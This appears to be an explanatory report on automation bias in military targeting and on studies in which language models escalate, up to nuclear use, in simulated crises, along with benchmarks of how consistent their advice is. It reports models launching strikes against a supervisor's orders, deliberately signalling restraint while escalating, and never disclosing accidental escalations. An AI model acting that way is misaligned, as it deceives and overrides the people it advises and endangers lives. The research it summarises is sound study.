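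An Australian team, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, studied a simpler kind of tool, software that labels objects in a video (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, 2024). Participants watched short clips of a person who produced a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone or a camera, and had to decide whether to shoot. The AI label was correct, incorrect or absent. Labels had no significant effect on how often participants decided correctly, even after the team blurred the footage to make the labels more useful. Many participants stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake.

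The participants' accounts suggest confirmation bias. With blurred footage, participants said the label had a positive effect in 22% of responses to incorrect labels and a negative effect in 25% of responses to correct ones. The team thinks that people liked labels that matched their own reading of the scene and disliked labels that contradicted it, whether or not the label was right. Participants were also very confident in their wrong decisions. The clips lasted about 20 seconds and some participants felt no urgency, so the result applies to situations in which people have time to look and can see the scene for themselves, which an officer working from a file on a distant building cannot.

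Senior officers also seem to be fairly selective about when they trust AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, varying the features of a hypothetical system to see which ones changed their opinions. Officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise, and was subject to some human control and international oversight. Attitudes don't always predict behaviour, however. If officers trust a system more because someone reviews its output, each of them may also check it less, assuming someone else will.

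### The Patriot shootdowns and Lavender

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Units' established practice of defaulting towards the automated settings made the failures worse.

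The Patriot case therefore involves procedure as well as crews' excessive trust in a machine. An operator who follows a procedure that favours the automatic setting is doing his job. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders rather than with the operator's psychology. Training operators to be sceptical would do little good while the procedure stayed the same.

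The crew of the USS Vincennes made the reverse mistake in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead.

Lavender, the Israeli system that identifies suspected militants, is the most disputed case. According to press reports summarised in *Black Box Warfare*, it identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the Gaza campaign, and many operators trusted it so much that they approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, compared with 18,500 hours if each review took half an hour.

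The Israeli military rejects this account. It says that its AI tools are used only to gather intelligence at an early stage, that later steps corroborate each target and estimate the harm to civilians, and that only a commander can decide to attack. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports that reviews took only seconds were probably wrong. In their reading of later press coverage, the important factor was the level of confidence that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

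If they are right, the main decision came before any individual review. Lowering the accepted level of confidence puts more names on the list, and more of them will be wrong. A reviewer who confirms that a name meets the standard has done what he was asked to do, however low the standard is. Allowing twenty seconds per name would add to the problem, since nobody can test a doubtful identification in that time. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the duty to verify targets. According to *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, the legal debate about AI has focused on the operators, including their time to decide and their biases. The Lavender dispute suggests that lawyers should examine just as closely who set the threshold.

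### Why another reviewer may not help

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 are wrong. A reviewer who checks separate sources and catches 80% of the errors lets two through, while one who reads the software's own summary and catches 10% lets nine through. Both have the power to refuse a recommendation, and an organisation chart would show a human in the loop in both cases.

Adding a second reviewer helps in proportion to how many of the remaining errors he catches. If the first catches a share c₁ of the errors and the second catches a share c₂ of those that are left, the number of wrong recommendations that get through is

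10 × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂)

Out of 10 errors, two reviewers who each catch 80% by separate means will miss 0.4 on average. Two who read the same summary and each catch 10% will miss 8.1. The second of these will probably catch less than 10%, because the errors the first reviewer missed already looked convincing to someone with the same information.

Adding a second reviewer can increase the number of errors that get through. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of wrong recommendations when he works alone, but only 60% when he knows a colleague will check them after him. If the colleague reads only the summary and catches 10% of the rest, 36% of the wrong recommendations get through, compared with 20% when the first reviewer works alone. These rates are invented, but an increase in errors is plausible wherever each reviewer knows about the other.

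Good reviewers also become unpopular. Suppose a careful reviewer refuses eight of the 10 wrong recommendations and 5% of the 990 sound ones, which is about 50. To a commander who wants his targets struck, the reviewer looks wrong in 50 of his 58 refusals. The commander may replace him with someone more agreeable, after which the refusal rate will fall and the work will appear to go more smoothly. It helps if a refusal triggers a second look instead of cancelling the strike. At half an hour each, rechecking 58 files would take 29 hours, or about one working day for four people.

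A command could test its reviewers by planting files it knows are wrong and counting how many they reject, as long as it removes any they approve before anyone acts on them. If reviewers stop 16 of 20 planted files, they are probably doing real checking, but if they stop only two, the approval step is close to a formality.

### Training, delay and independent checks

The cadets' results are encouraging, but they don't prove that training works, because people aren't assigned to West Point at random. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that people with a middling background in AI rely on it most. If so, a short introductory course could increase a novice's reliance before longer study reduced it. Their data compare different people at one moment, though, so they can't show how one person's reliance would change during a course. CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass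 examinations for their role and that units certify regularly. Such examinations would be most useful if they included cases where the AI's recommendation is wrong.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on accidents with Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and air-defence systems. It recommends changes to design and procedures as well as training, which fits the Patriot case.

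Forcing people to wait before they approve a machine's recommendation is a popular idea, but little direct evidence supports it. None of the experiments with cadets, soldiers or the public compared people who had to wait with people who didn't. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers after AI advice 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time pressure is hard to separate. As at Minab, a delay can help only if people use it to consult new information.

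The evidence for independent checking is somewhat better. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with an output and verify it. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This makes the Israeli result harder to interpret. More detail made soldiers as willing to approve the software's strikes as a human officer's, and the abstract reports that explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation. But greater willingness to approve is an improvement only if the recommendations are right, and detail supplied by the same system may make a wrong file look more complete without helping the reader find the error.

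Independent checking also requires people who can still do the work without the software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that repeated deference may erode this ability, and that weaker judgement may then lead to more reliance, which weakens judgement further. They do not measure this effect, but the aircraft experiment gives their argument some support, since the participants who were worst at the task relied most on the AI. In the reviewer example, if years of using the software cut the careful reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 50%, five wrong recommendations would get through instead of two, even though the software and the procedure had not changed. An army could watch for this by testing its analysts without the software once a year and comparing the scores.

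## Escalation by language models in simulated crises

Human review protects least when the software's mistakes are all biased in the same direction. If a language model's advice in a crisis tends towards force, a staff that accepts most of it will move towards force too. Nobody can measure this bias in real nuclear crises, so researchers put language models into simulated crises and record the models' choices.

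### How a simulated crisis works

These simulations are wargames in which language models, instead of people, choose the moves. The researcher writes a role for each model, describing a country's forces, what it stands to lose and its leader's temperament. Each turn, a program sends each model the current situation and a list of permitted actions, and the model returns a choice, usually with a written reason. The program then works out the consequences and adds them to the history. The models have no record of earlier turns except what the program includes in the prompt.

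The list of actions often forms a ladder, an idea from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, who described 44 steps of escalation in 1965. Researchers give each rung a score and may report a model's average score, its highest score, or the share of games in which it crossed a set threshold. These measures can give very different impressions. On one recent ladder, a diplomatic protest scores 3, a border incursion 50 and a single battlefield nuclear strike 450. A model that protests nine times and then launches one nuclear strike averages about 48, slightly less than a model that only makes border incursions.

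### The 2024 studies

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models control eight fictional nations in simulations. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama 2, according to a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight nations for 14 days, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The nations chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a war, and another model described the consequences.

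*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes a study in which all five models escalated early and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. The models also tended to build up arms, and their escalations followed no predictable pattern. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, and violent or nuclear actions were rare. No people played the game, so the study could not show whether the models were more warlike than human players.

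Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison the same year. They gave national security experts and language models the same two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. People and models played separately, and choices in the first move didn't change the briefing for the second, so every player given the same version faced the same situation. According to the study, as quoted in Touchent (2026), *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario". Later summaries sometimes omit "can be".

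These models are now old, but newer ones have not clearly behaved better. Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 later models, including o1 and Claude 3.5, and found that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders and that stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a longer game between two models at a time. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

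The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the early Cold War. State Alpha had better technology, 1,944 warheads and a cautious president. State Beta had a much larger army, 347 warheads and a leader described as unpredictable and dramatic. The cause of the crisis varied across seven scenarios, and examples included allies who would defect at any sign of weakness and an intelligence report that the opponent was about to strike first.

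On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then gave a public signal of what it intended to do and the action it actually took, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. The escalation ladder had 30 rungs, from complete surrender (−95) to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and cities (1000). The models saw the verbal descriptions of the rungs but not the numbers.

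The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game outright; otherwise the side with more territory after the last turn won. If both sides launched all-out nuclear war on the same turn, the game ended in mutual destruction.

Payne also added random accidents. Any nuclear action, even a signal, had a 5% to 15% chance of moving up by one to three rungs, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

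| Model | Wins against rivals | Reached 450 (tactical nuclear use) or higher | Reached 850 (threat to cities) or higher | Reached 1000 (all-out war) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 12 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 of 12 | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 12 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are less precise than they look because each model filled only 14 seats, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. A rate of 86% is 12 seats, 79% is 11, and Claude and Gemini differ by one seat.

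No model chose any of the eight concession options in about 658 moves, even when it was losing. These options ranged from symbolic gestures of restraint to surrender, and one was simply to stop military activity and propose a ceasefire. The mildest action any model took was to return all its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times.

Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of actions on the nuclear part of the ladder, and after only 18% of actions at 450 or higher. Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine" about crossing the nuclear threshold (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

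*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) also reports deliberate deception. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time on the low rungs, but went beyond them 70% of the time on the middle rungs. In one case the opponent expected restraint, and Claude wrote that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation". But some of the measured gap between signals and actions comes from the game's design. Accidents only push actions upwards, so they can look like broken promises. Payne lists GPT-5.2 as signalling 725 and acting at 1000 in one game, although it had also chosen 725 and an accident raised the action to 1000. An opponent also saw a signal only after both sides had moved, so a false signal could mislead it only about later turns.

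Accidental escalations happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited it to consider doing so. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, and the rules gave them no way to tell the difference.

### What the 95% figure counts

The most widely quoted figure from the tournament, 95%, refers to two different results. Both sides made nuclear signals or went further in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side did so in all 21. Payne separately reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with battlefield weapons, in 20 of the 21 games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the signalling figure in its headline and the tactical-use figure in a quotation from Payne. Neither figure is the share of games that ended in nuclear war, but the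 models did more than make threats.

The figure for tactical use is probably somewhat too high. Payne counts every action at 450 or above as use, but the rungs at 850 and 950 are threats against cities in which no weapon goes off. He says that on three occasions a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If no weapon followed in any of those games, nuclear use occurred in 17 of 21 games, or 81%. The figures for each model could be further off, because a side that only threatened cities after its opponent had used a weapon also counts as a user.

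All-out war happened three times, always in games between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it was told that the side that struck first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a lower choice. It had chosen 950 (a final warning before a strategic strike) in one game and 725 (several tactical strikes) in the other. In some footnotes, Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war, but he corrects this in the main text.

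A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, takes its title from this count of two to one and uses it to show how a technically accurate headline can mislead. The rate of accidental war depends on the odds that Payne wrote into the rules. The count does show how close to the top of the ladder the models went. The rung above 950 is 1000, so any accident at 950 means all-out war, and a model that chooses 950 runs a 5% to 15% chance of it, even if it does not intend to launch.

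Claude never reached all-out war (1000 on the escalation scale) in its 14 games, and Payne thinks it treated this as a line it would not cross. Fourteen games are too few to rely on that. If Claude's true rate of all-out war were 19% per game, it would still have about a one in 20 chance of playing 14 games without one.

### GPT-5.2 under deadlines

Nine of the games had only a 40-turn limit, and the other 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of the three models. It reached rung 450 in one of six seats and lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, it reached 450 in all eight seats and won six of the eight games. Its median highest rung rose from 175 (moving tactical weapons forward) to 900 (between threatening cities and preparing to hit them). If deadlines made no difference and the seats were independent,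 a split this lopsided in the seats that reached 450 would occur about three times in 1,000.

One game shows how the change happened. GPT-5.2 and Claude competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

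Claude's median highest rung stayed around 850 in both conditions, but its wins fell from six of six to two of six. It had come to predict restraint from GPT-5.2 and did not predict that the restraint would end. Gemini made the same mistake.

The deadline may not be the only cause. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and the wording of some came close to calling for nuclear weapons. One included the phrase "success requires decisive nuclear action", and another "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario. In an appendix, he says that GPT-5.2 had de-escalated in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario when no deadline was enforced. This suggests that the deadline mattered, but those rounds don't appear to be among the 21 games. Playing each scenario with and without a deadline would separate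 the two effects.

A model's restraint in one scenario is poor evidence of how it will behave in another. A buyer who tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have concluded that it was too restrained, but in a real missile warning the prompt would almost certainly include a deadline.

### Why the models escalate

Much of the escalation in Payne's game was sensible play under its rules. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, so a concession could only lose ground. The rules did not reward settlements or take deaths into account. A side that attacked its opponent's cities won unless the opponent did the same on that turn. GPT-5.2 was punished for restraint in every open-ended game against a rival.

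Touchent's experiment isolates the goal of winning. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt said the country's leaders expected the model to win, and the model made one decision, on the last turn. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a launch in 90% of English runs when its side would otherwise lose, and in none when the sides were level or its side was ahead. This is consistent with launching only when it sees no other way to win. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in every English run, including those in which its side was already winning comfortably. Launching guaranteed victory at no risk, so it was the best move under the rules, but the model did not bring in any reason from outside the rules to hold back.

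The list of actions also affects how often games reach nuclear use. Six of Payne's 30 rungs are at 450 or above, so a player choosing at random would pick one of them 20% of the time. In an average game of about 16 turns, that player would have a 97% chance of doing so at least once. A high share of games with nuclear use is therefore weak evidence by itself that the models tend to escalate. The models chose these rungs less often than a random player would. According to an appendix, 28 moves at 450 or above were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also chosen such a move on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658 moves, or 11%.

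By the same test, a random player would have picked one of the eight concession options about 175 times in 658 moves, but the models never picked one. The list of actions can't explain the difference, though the scoring might.

Another possible explanation is the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats, commitment and resolve, with much less about ending a war or tolerating defeat. Governments also publicly overstate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would therefore learn from the threats but not from those private discussions.

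Touchent offers some indirect evidence for this. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese translation. When Touchent kept the English prompt and changed only the language in which the model had to reason, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 37% in Japanese. In Japanese it brought up moral costs and lost lives, which the prompt never mentioned. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons reflects the memory of the atomic bombings.

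That fits the idea that models draw on different texts in different languages. But Touchent could not inspect the training data, and the developers' later safety training may also vary by language. Five of the nine models launched most of the time in every language, so training text can't be the only influence.

Payne attributes GPT-5.2's restraint to training in which human raters reward answers they consider harmless. He thinks this training raised the pressure needed before the model escalated but did not rule escalation out. Panda and Reddie reverse his hypothesis, describing it as an explanation of why models escalate. Outsiders cannot check Payne's hypothesis without details of how OpenAI trained the model.

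Finally, the models had nothing to lose. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that a model may describe nuclear war without anything that plays that role. People in a wargame also know that nobody will die, but they bring their careers and habits to it. Some evidence suggests that the game setting itself matters. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a board game.

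### Newer models and human players

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have replaced the models that Payne tested, and no rerun of his tournament on their successors appears to be public. Touchent's study includes some newer models, but it gives them a single decision with no risk of retaliation, which is a much simpler test than Payne's. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and proliferation as well as escalation.

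No group of people seems to have played Payne's game either, so nobody knows whether generals or students would have used fewer nuclear weapons under the same rules. This is a serious gap because Payne compares the models with the record since 1945, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon. Real leaders, unlike the game's players, were not awarded territory for moving up an escalation ladder. Payne also notes that the record may make people look more restrained than they are, since 80 years without nuclear use could be partly due to luck.

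Other researchers have started to compare models with humans in different games. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models and a group of MBA students the same prompts and lists of actions in four simulations. The students' choices are weaker evidence than generals' choices would be of what a national security staff would do. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compared eight models in an invented crisis over Greenland with the behaviour of governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015. Those governments were acting in real disputes, but they could do many things that a model choosing from eight actions can't.

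Simulations designed differently can produce milder results. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes an analyst's model-run simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and most games ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. The analyst's tabletop exercises had similar results. Payne's games nearly always produced a winner, probably as much because of his five-point rule as because of the models.

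### From a game to a command staff

Panda and Reddie object to calling these experiments wargames. They argue that a wargame exists to study human judgement, so a game between two models provides evidence about models and very little about how people would fight a nuclear war. Payne largely agrees that the scenarios are artificial, and he says that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He defends the work by arguing that models already support military analysis and that people should know how the models reason before relying on them.

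The objection applies most strongly to using the percentages as forecasts. A model helping a command staff would probably summarise reports or draft options. It would not play a leader described as dramatic, or gain territory for choosing a higher rung. An 86% rate of nuclear use in Payne's game therefore does not mean Claude would recommend nuclear use in 86% of real crises.

The objection applies less to the conditions that produced the escalation, because a real staff might also tell a model that it must not lose, give it a deadline and ask it to choose from a fixed list. If these instructions change a model's choices in a simulation, developers have a reason to test them before a staff uses the model, even if the size of the change would be different in practice.

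The missing concessions may matter most when a model drafts options for an officer, who can't choose a ceasefire that isn't among them. Payne's experiment does not show that a model would leave one out, because his models chose actions from a list that already included concessions. A model that never picks a concession might still describe one when asked for alternatives. Researchers could test this by giving models realistic staff requests and counting how often a draft includes an option that accepts a loss.

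## Advice that changes when the question is asked again

Payne's percentages describe whole tournaments, but an officer who consults a model in a crisis usually reads one answer. How much he can learn from it depends on whether the model would give the same answer if he asked again a minute later.

Two models could each recommend a nuclear threat in 20% of their answers. One might do so in the same fifth of situations every time, so testers could identify those situations and warn the staff, while the other might do so one time in five whatever the situation. Their average escalation scores would be identical, but staff could not predict when the second model would recommend a threat. Inconsistency is therefore a separate fault from aggression, and testers can find it only by asking the same question repeatedly.

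Some variation can be useful to a planner who wants ideas, and in many crises two competent advisers would also disagree. Variation does harm when a reader mistakes one draft for the model's consistent answer.

### Why repeated answers differ

A language model writes an answer one word (or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the software always picks the most likely word, and at 1 it draws words according to the model's probabilities. Once two answers differ by a word, the model continues each from different text, so they can end in different recommendations.

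Setting the temperature to zero does not fully stop a model's advice from changing between runs. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), which concerns language models in medicine, cites research in which answers still varied on settings that should have made them identical. Part of the cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which they add numbers. The tiny difference changes the model's choice of word only when two words are almost equally likely, but this can happen at many points in a long answer.

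The wording of the question matters as well, since two officers facing the same crisis will rarely type the same sentence.

### Free-form advice in a Taiwan crisis

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth tested both causes on five models of that period. They adapted the Taiwan game from Lamparth's earlier comparison of models with experts, but let each model write its own advice to the president. In each simulation, they collected 20 answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 1 and compared all 190 pairs.

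The researchers scored each pair of answers with software that represents each word by its meaning in context and matches it with the closest word in the other answer. Identical answers score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. They calibrated the scale on ordinary questions. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the form gave 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference in meaning.

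All five models' answers varied far more than rephrasing could explain. One pair of answers from GPT-4 scored 0.73. The first advised the president to withdraw a damaged destroyer for repairs and send no more troops for now. The second advised spending $200 million on automated defences for the task force and letting crews use flares and sound cannon against Chinese maritime militia. Both also proposed talks through the United Nations, so a high score does not mean two answers have nothing in common. The score also doesn't measure which differences would matter to a president.

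Shrivastava and colleagues then wrote 20 versions of the briefing with the same meaning, set the temperature to zero, and took one answer to each. They left out Claude because its supplier does not guarantee identical answers at that setting. The answers still differed in meaning by about as much as repeated answers to a single prompt at a temperature of 0.2, though GPT-4's differed less. For every model, rewording caused less variation than a temperature of 1 did. The results show changes to the prompt mattering more than chance mainly when the changes were larger, such as a different crisis or a different role for the adviser, which might reasonably change the advice. The paper's abstract gives the stronger impression that rewording can matter more than chance for most models.

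A supplier could therefore make a tool look more consistent than it is by setting the temperature to zero. An officer who repeated a question word for word would nearly always get the same reply, but a colleague who phrased it differently might get other advice. Asking narrower questions may help more than lowering the temperature. The models' answers varied less when they were asked how to respond to a specific incident, in which an American ship misfired and caused Chinese casualties, than when they were asked about the whole crisis.

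### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Shrivastava and colleagues studied one crisis, and four of their five models came from OpenAI. In August 2026, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues from CSIS, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, published a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Experts in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation and the rest concern arms control, building nuclear weapons, and stopping others from building them. The team varied which state the model advised, gave every version to eight models five times, and collected about 380,000 answers.

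In the escalation scenarios, a model had five options, which were not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The team shuffled the options for each run because models can favour a position in a list. Llama, for example, picked whichever option came second 65% of the time in the two-option questions on arms control. Because of the shuffling, the five runs were not identical, so some of the measured disagreement comes from the order of the options. This effect was probably small in the escalation scenarios, where models chose each position between 17% and 23% of the time, against an even share of 20%.

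The simplest measure of consistency is the share of prompts on which all five answers match. This test is strict, because a model that gives its most common answer 85% of the time will give it five times in a row in only 44% of cases (0.85⁵).

Krippendorff's alpha, the second measure, treats the five runs as five judges and allows for the agreement that would arise by luck:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

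If two answers to the same prompt differ 20% of the time, and two answers drawn at random from all the prompts differ 60% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.60, or about 0.67. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

For escalation, the team sorted answers into three tiers (no escalation, conventional force and nuclear force) and counted answers in the same tier as agreeing. A model could therefore switch between threatening a nuclear strike and launching one without lowering its alpha. Alpha is also misleading when nearly every answer is the same. DeepSeek advised states against building nuclear weapons 99.93% of the time, but its alpha on those questions was about zero because chance alone would have produced almost perfect agreement.

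| Model | Nuclear threat or use | Nuclear use | All five answers the same | Mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 47% | 17% | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% | 0.46 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 13% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% | 0.78 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% | 0.57 |
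| GPT-5.2 | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% | 0.68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% | 0.65 |

The first two columns give shares of escalation answers, and the next two give shares of escalation prompts. Across all eight models, the five answers matched on 43% of escalation prompts. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and on 11% the five answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation at all. The answers matched more often on arms control (65%) and on whether to build nuclear weapons (99%).

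DeepSeek comes close to the second of the two imaginary models. It chose a nuclear option in 20% of its escalation answers, and 78% of those nuclear answers came from prompts that got a non-nuclear answer in other runs. Someone who asked each question once would correctly find that DeepSeek often recommends nuclear threats, but could not reliably tell in which situations it does so.

The benchmark has serious limits. Its questions have no right answers, so it cannot show that one model advises better than another. It also wasn't given to people, and officers asked the same question five times might contradict themselves too. According to Jensen's team, a fair comparison would need a wide range of experts because they disagree so much. But measuring whether people agree with themselves would be easier, since researchers could give a few dozen officers the same scenarios twice, some weeks apart.

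Multiple choice also hides answers that models would otherwise give. In a small check, the team added a "none of the above" option and asked for an alternative. The models chose this option in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 arms control alternatives were some form of conditional cooperation. Every prompt was in English, two team members wrote all the scenarios, and most developers have since released newer models.

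### The country, the framing and the language

Advice should sometimes depend on which state is asking. The models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. For GLM, the figures were 55% and 13%. This may partly reflect real differences in states' forces and doctrines. Pakistan, which had the second-highest rate at 20%, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In the small check, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

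The difference would matter to an American staff that used a model to play an opponent in planning. If North Korea's government is as ready to make nuclear threats as the models' answers imply, the staff gets a useful warning. If the models have learned an exaggerated reputation from English-language text, the staff will prepare for a more reckless opponent than it faces, and may act in ways that frighten North Korea. The benchmark can't distinguish between these possibilities.

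The team also added two sentences to some prompts. One reported that analysts saw a threat to the state's survival, and the other that some decision-makers favoured a strategic nuclear strike. Together they raised the share of nuclear options by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant effect on the other five models. A threat to survival might justify stronger advice, but an independent adviser should discount what decision-makers already favour. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the results don't show which one had the effect.

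A model's advice should not change with the language used when the facts and rules stay the same. In Touchent's board-game experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less often when it reasoned in Japanese, and language had large effects on some other models too. When its side was losing, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs in English and 43% in Japanese. When already winning, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of runs in English, 13% in Japanese, and every run in French and Portuguese. Allied staffs that put the same question to the same model in their own languages could therefore receive opposite advice. One of the Claude models translated the prompts, which may have shifted their meaning slightly, although the Japanese effect also appeared in Gemini.

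In the most troubling result, which involved no translation, an instruction to reason only in English raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate when winning from 40% to 93%, though the model was presumably reasoning in English already. Touchent thinks that forcing deliberate analysis pushed the model towards pure calculation of how to win. If so, an instruction that an officer might add to get more careful advice could more than double the rate at which the model recommends a launch.

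The 40% is itself a case of inconsistency, because the model launched in 12 of 30 runs of the same prompt. It launched in only one of the 13 runs where its reasoning included moral words such as "civilians", but in 11 of the other 17. The model wrote its reasons and its choice together, so this doesn't prove that the words caused the restraint, but it suggests how a small difference early in an answer could lead to a different decision.

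### Single questions and long contests

No model in the benchmark recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its escalation answers, yet the models in Payne's tournament reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64% to 86% of their games. Much of this gap arises because the first figure counts answers and the second counts games. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2% of its moves would do so at least once in 28% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). Payne's models were at or above the tactical nuclear level in 4% to 11% of their moves, and some of those moves were threats.

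GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, and the greater number of chances to choose nuclear use in a game can't explain its results. It chose nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its benchmark answers, in 64% of Payne's games, and in every one of Touchent's English runs. At its benchmark rate, it would have used nuclear weapons in about one in 600 games of 16 turns.

Touchent's model also made only one decision, so the length of Payne's games is not the main reason either. His experiment and Payne's are both contests that somebody wins. In the benchmark, a model only reads about a situation and recommends what the state should do. The benchmark keeps no score, so the model loses nothing by recommending restraint. It also offers a nuclear threat as an alternative to a strike, whereas in Touchent's game the model's side had already armed its weapons and only the launch remained.

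Long games probably also encourage escalation. In Payne's games, each side remembered the other's moves and could conclude that restraint was inviting attack, as GPT-5.2's restraint did in the games without a deadline. Touchent's prompt described nine rounds of escalation, which would give a model similar reasons to escalate. Nobody has tried to separate these influences by giving the same models the benchmark's scenarios with and without a winner, a deadline and a history.

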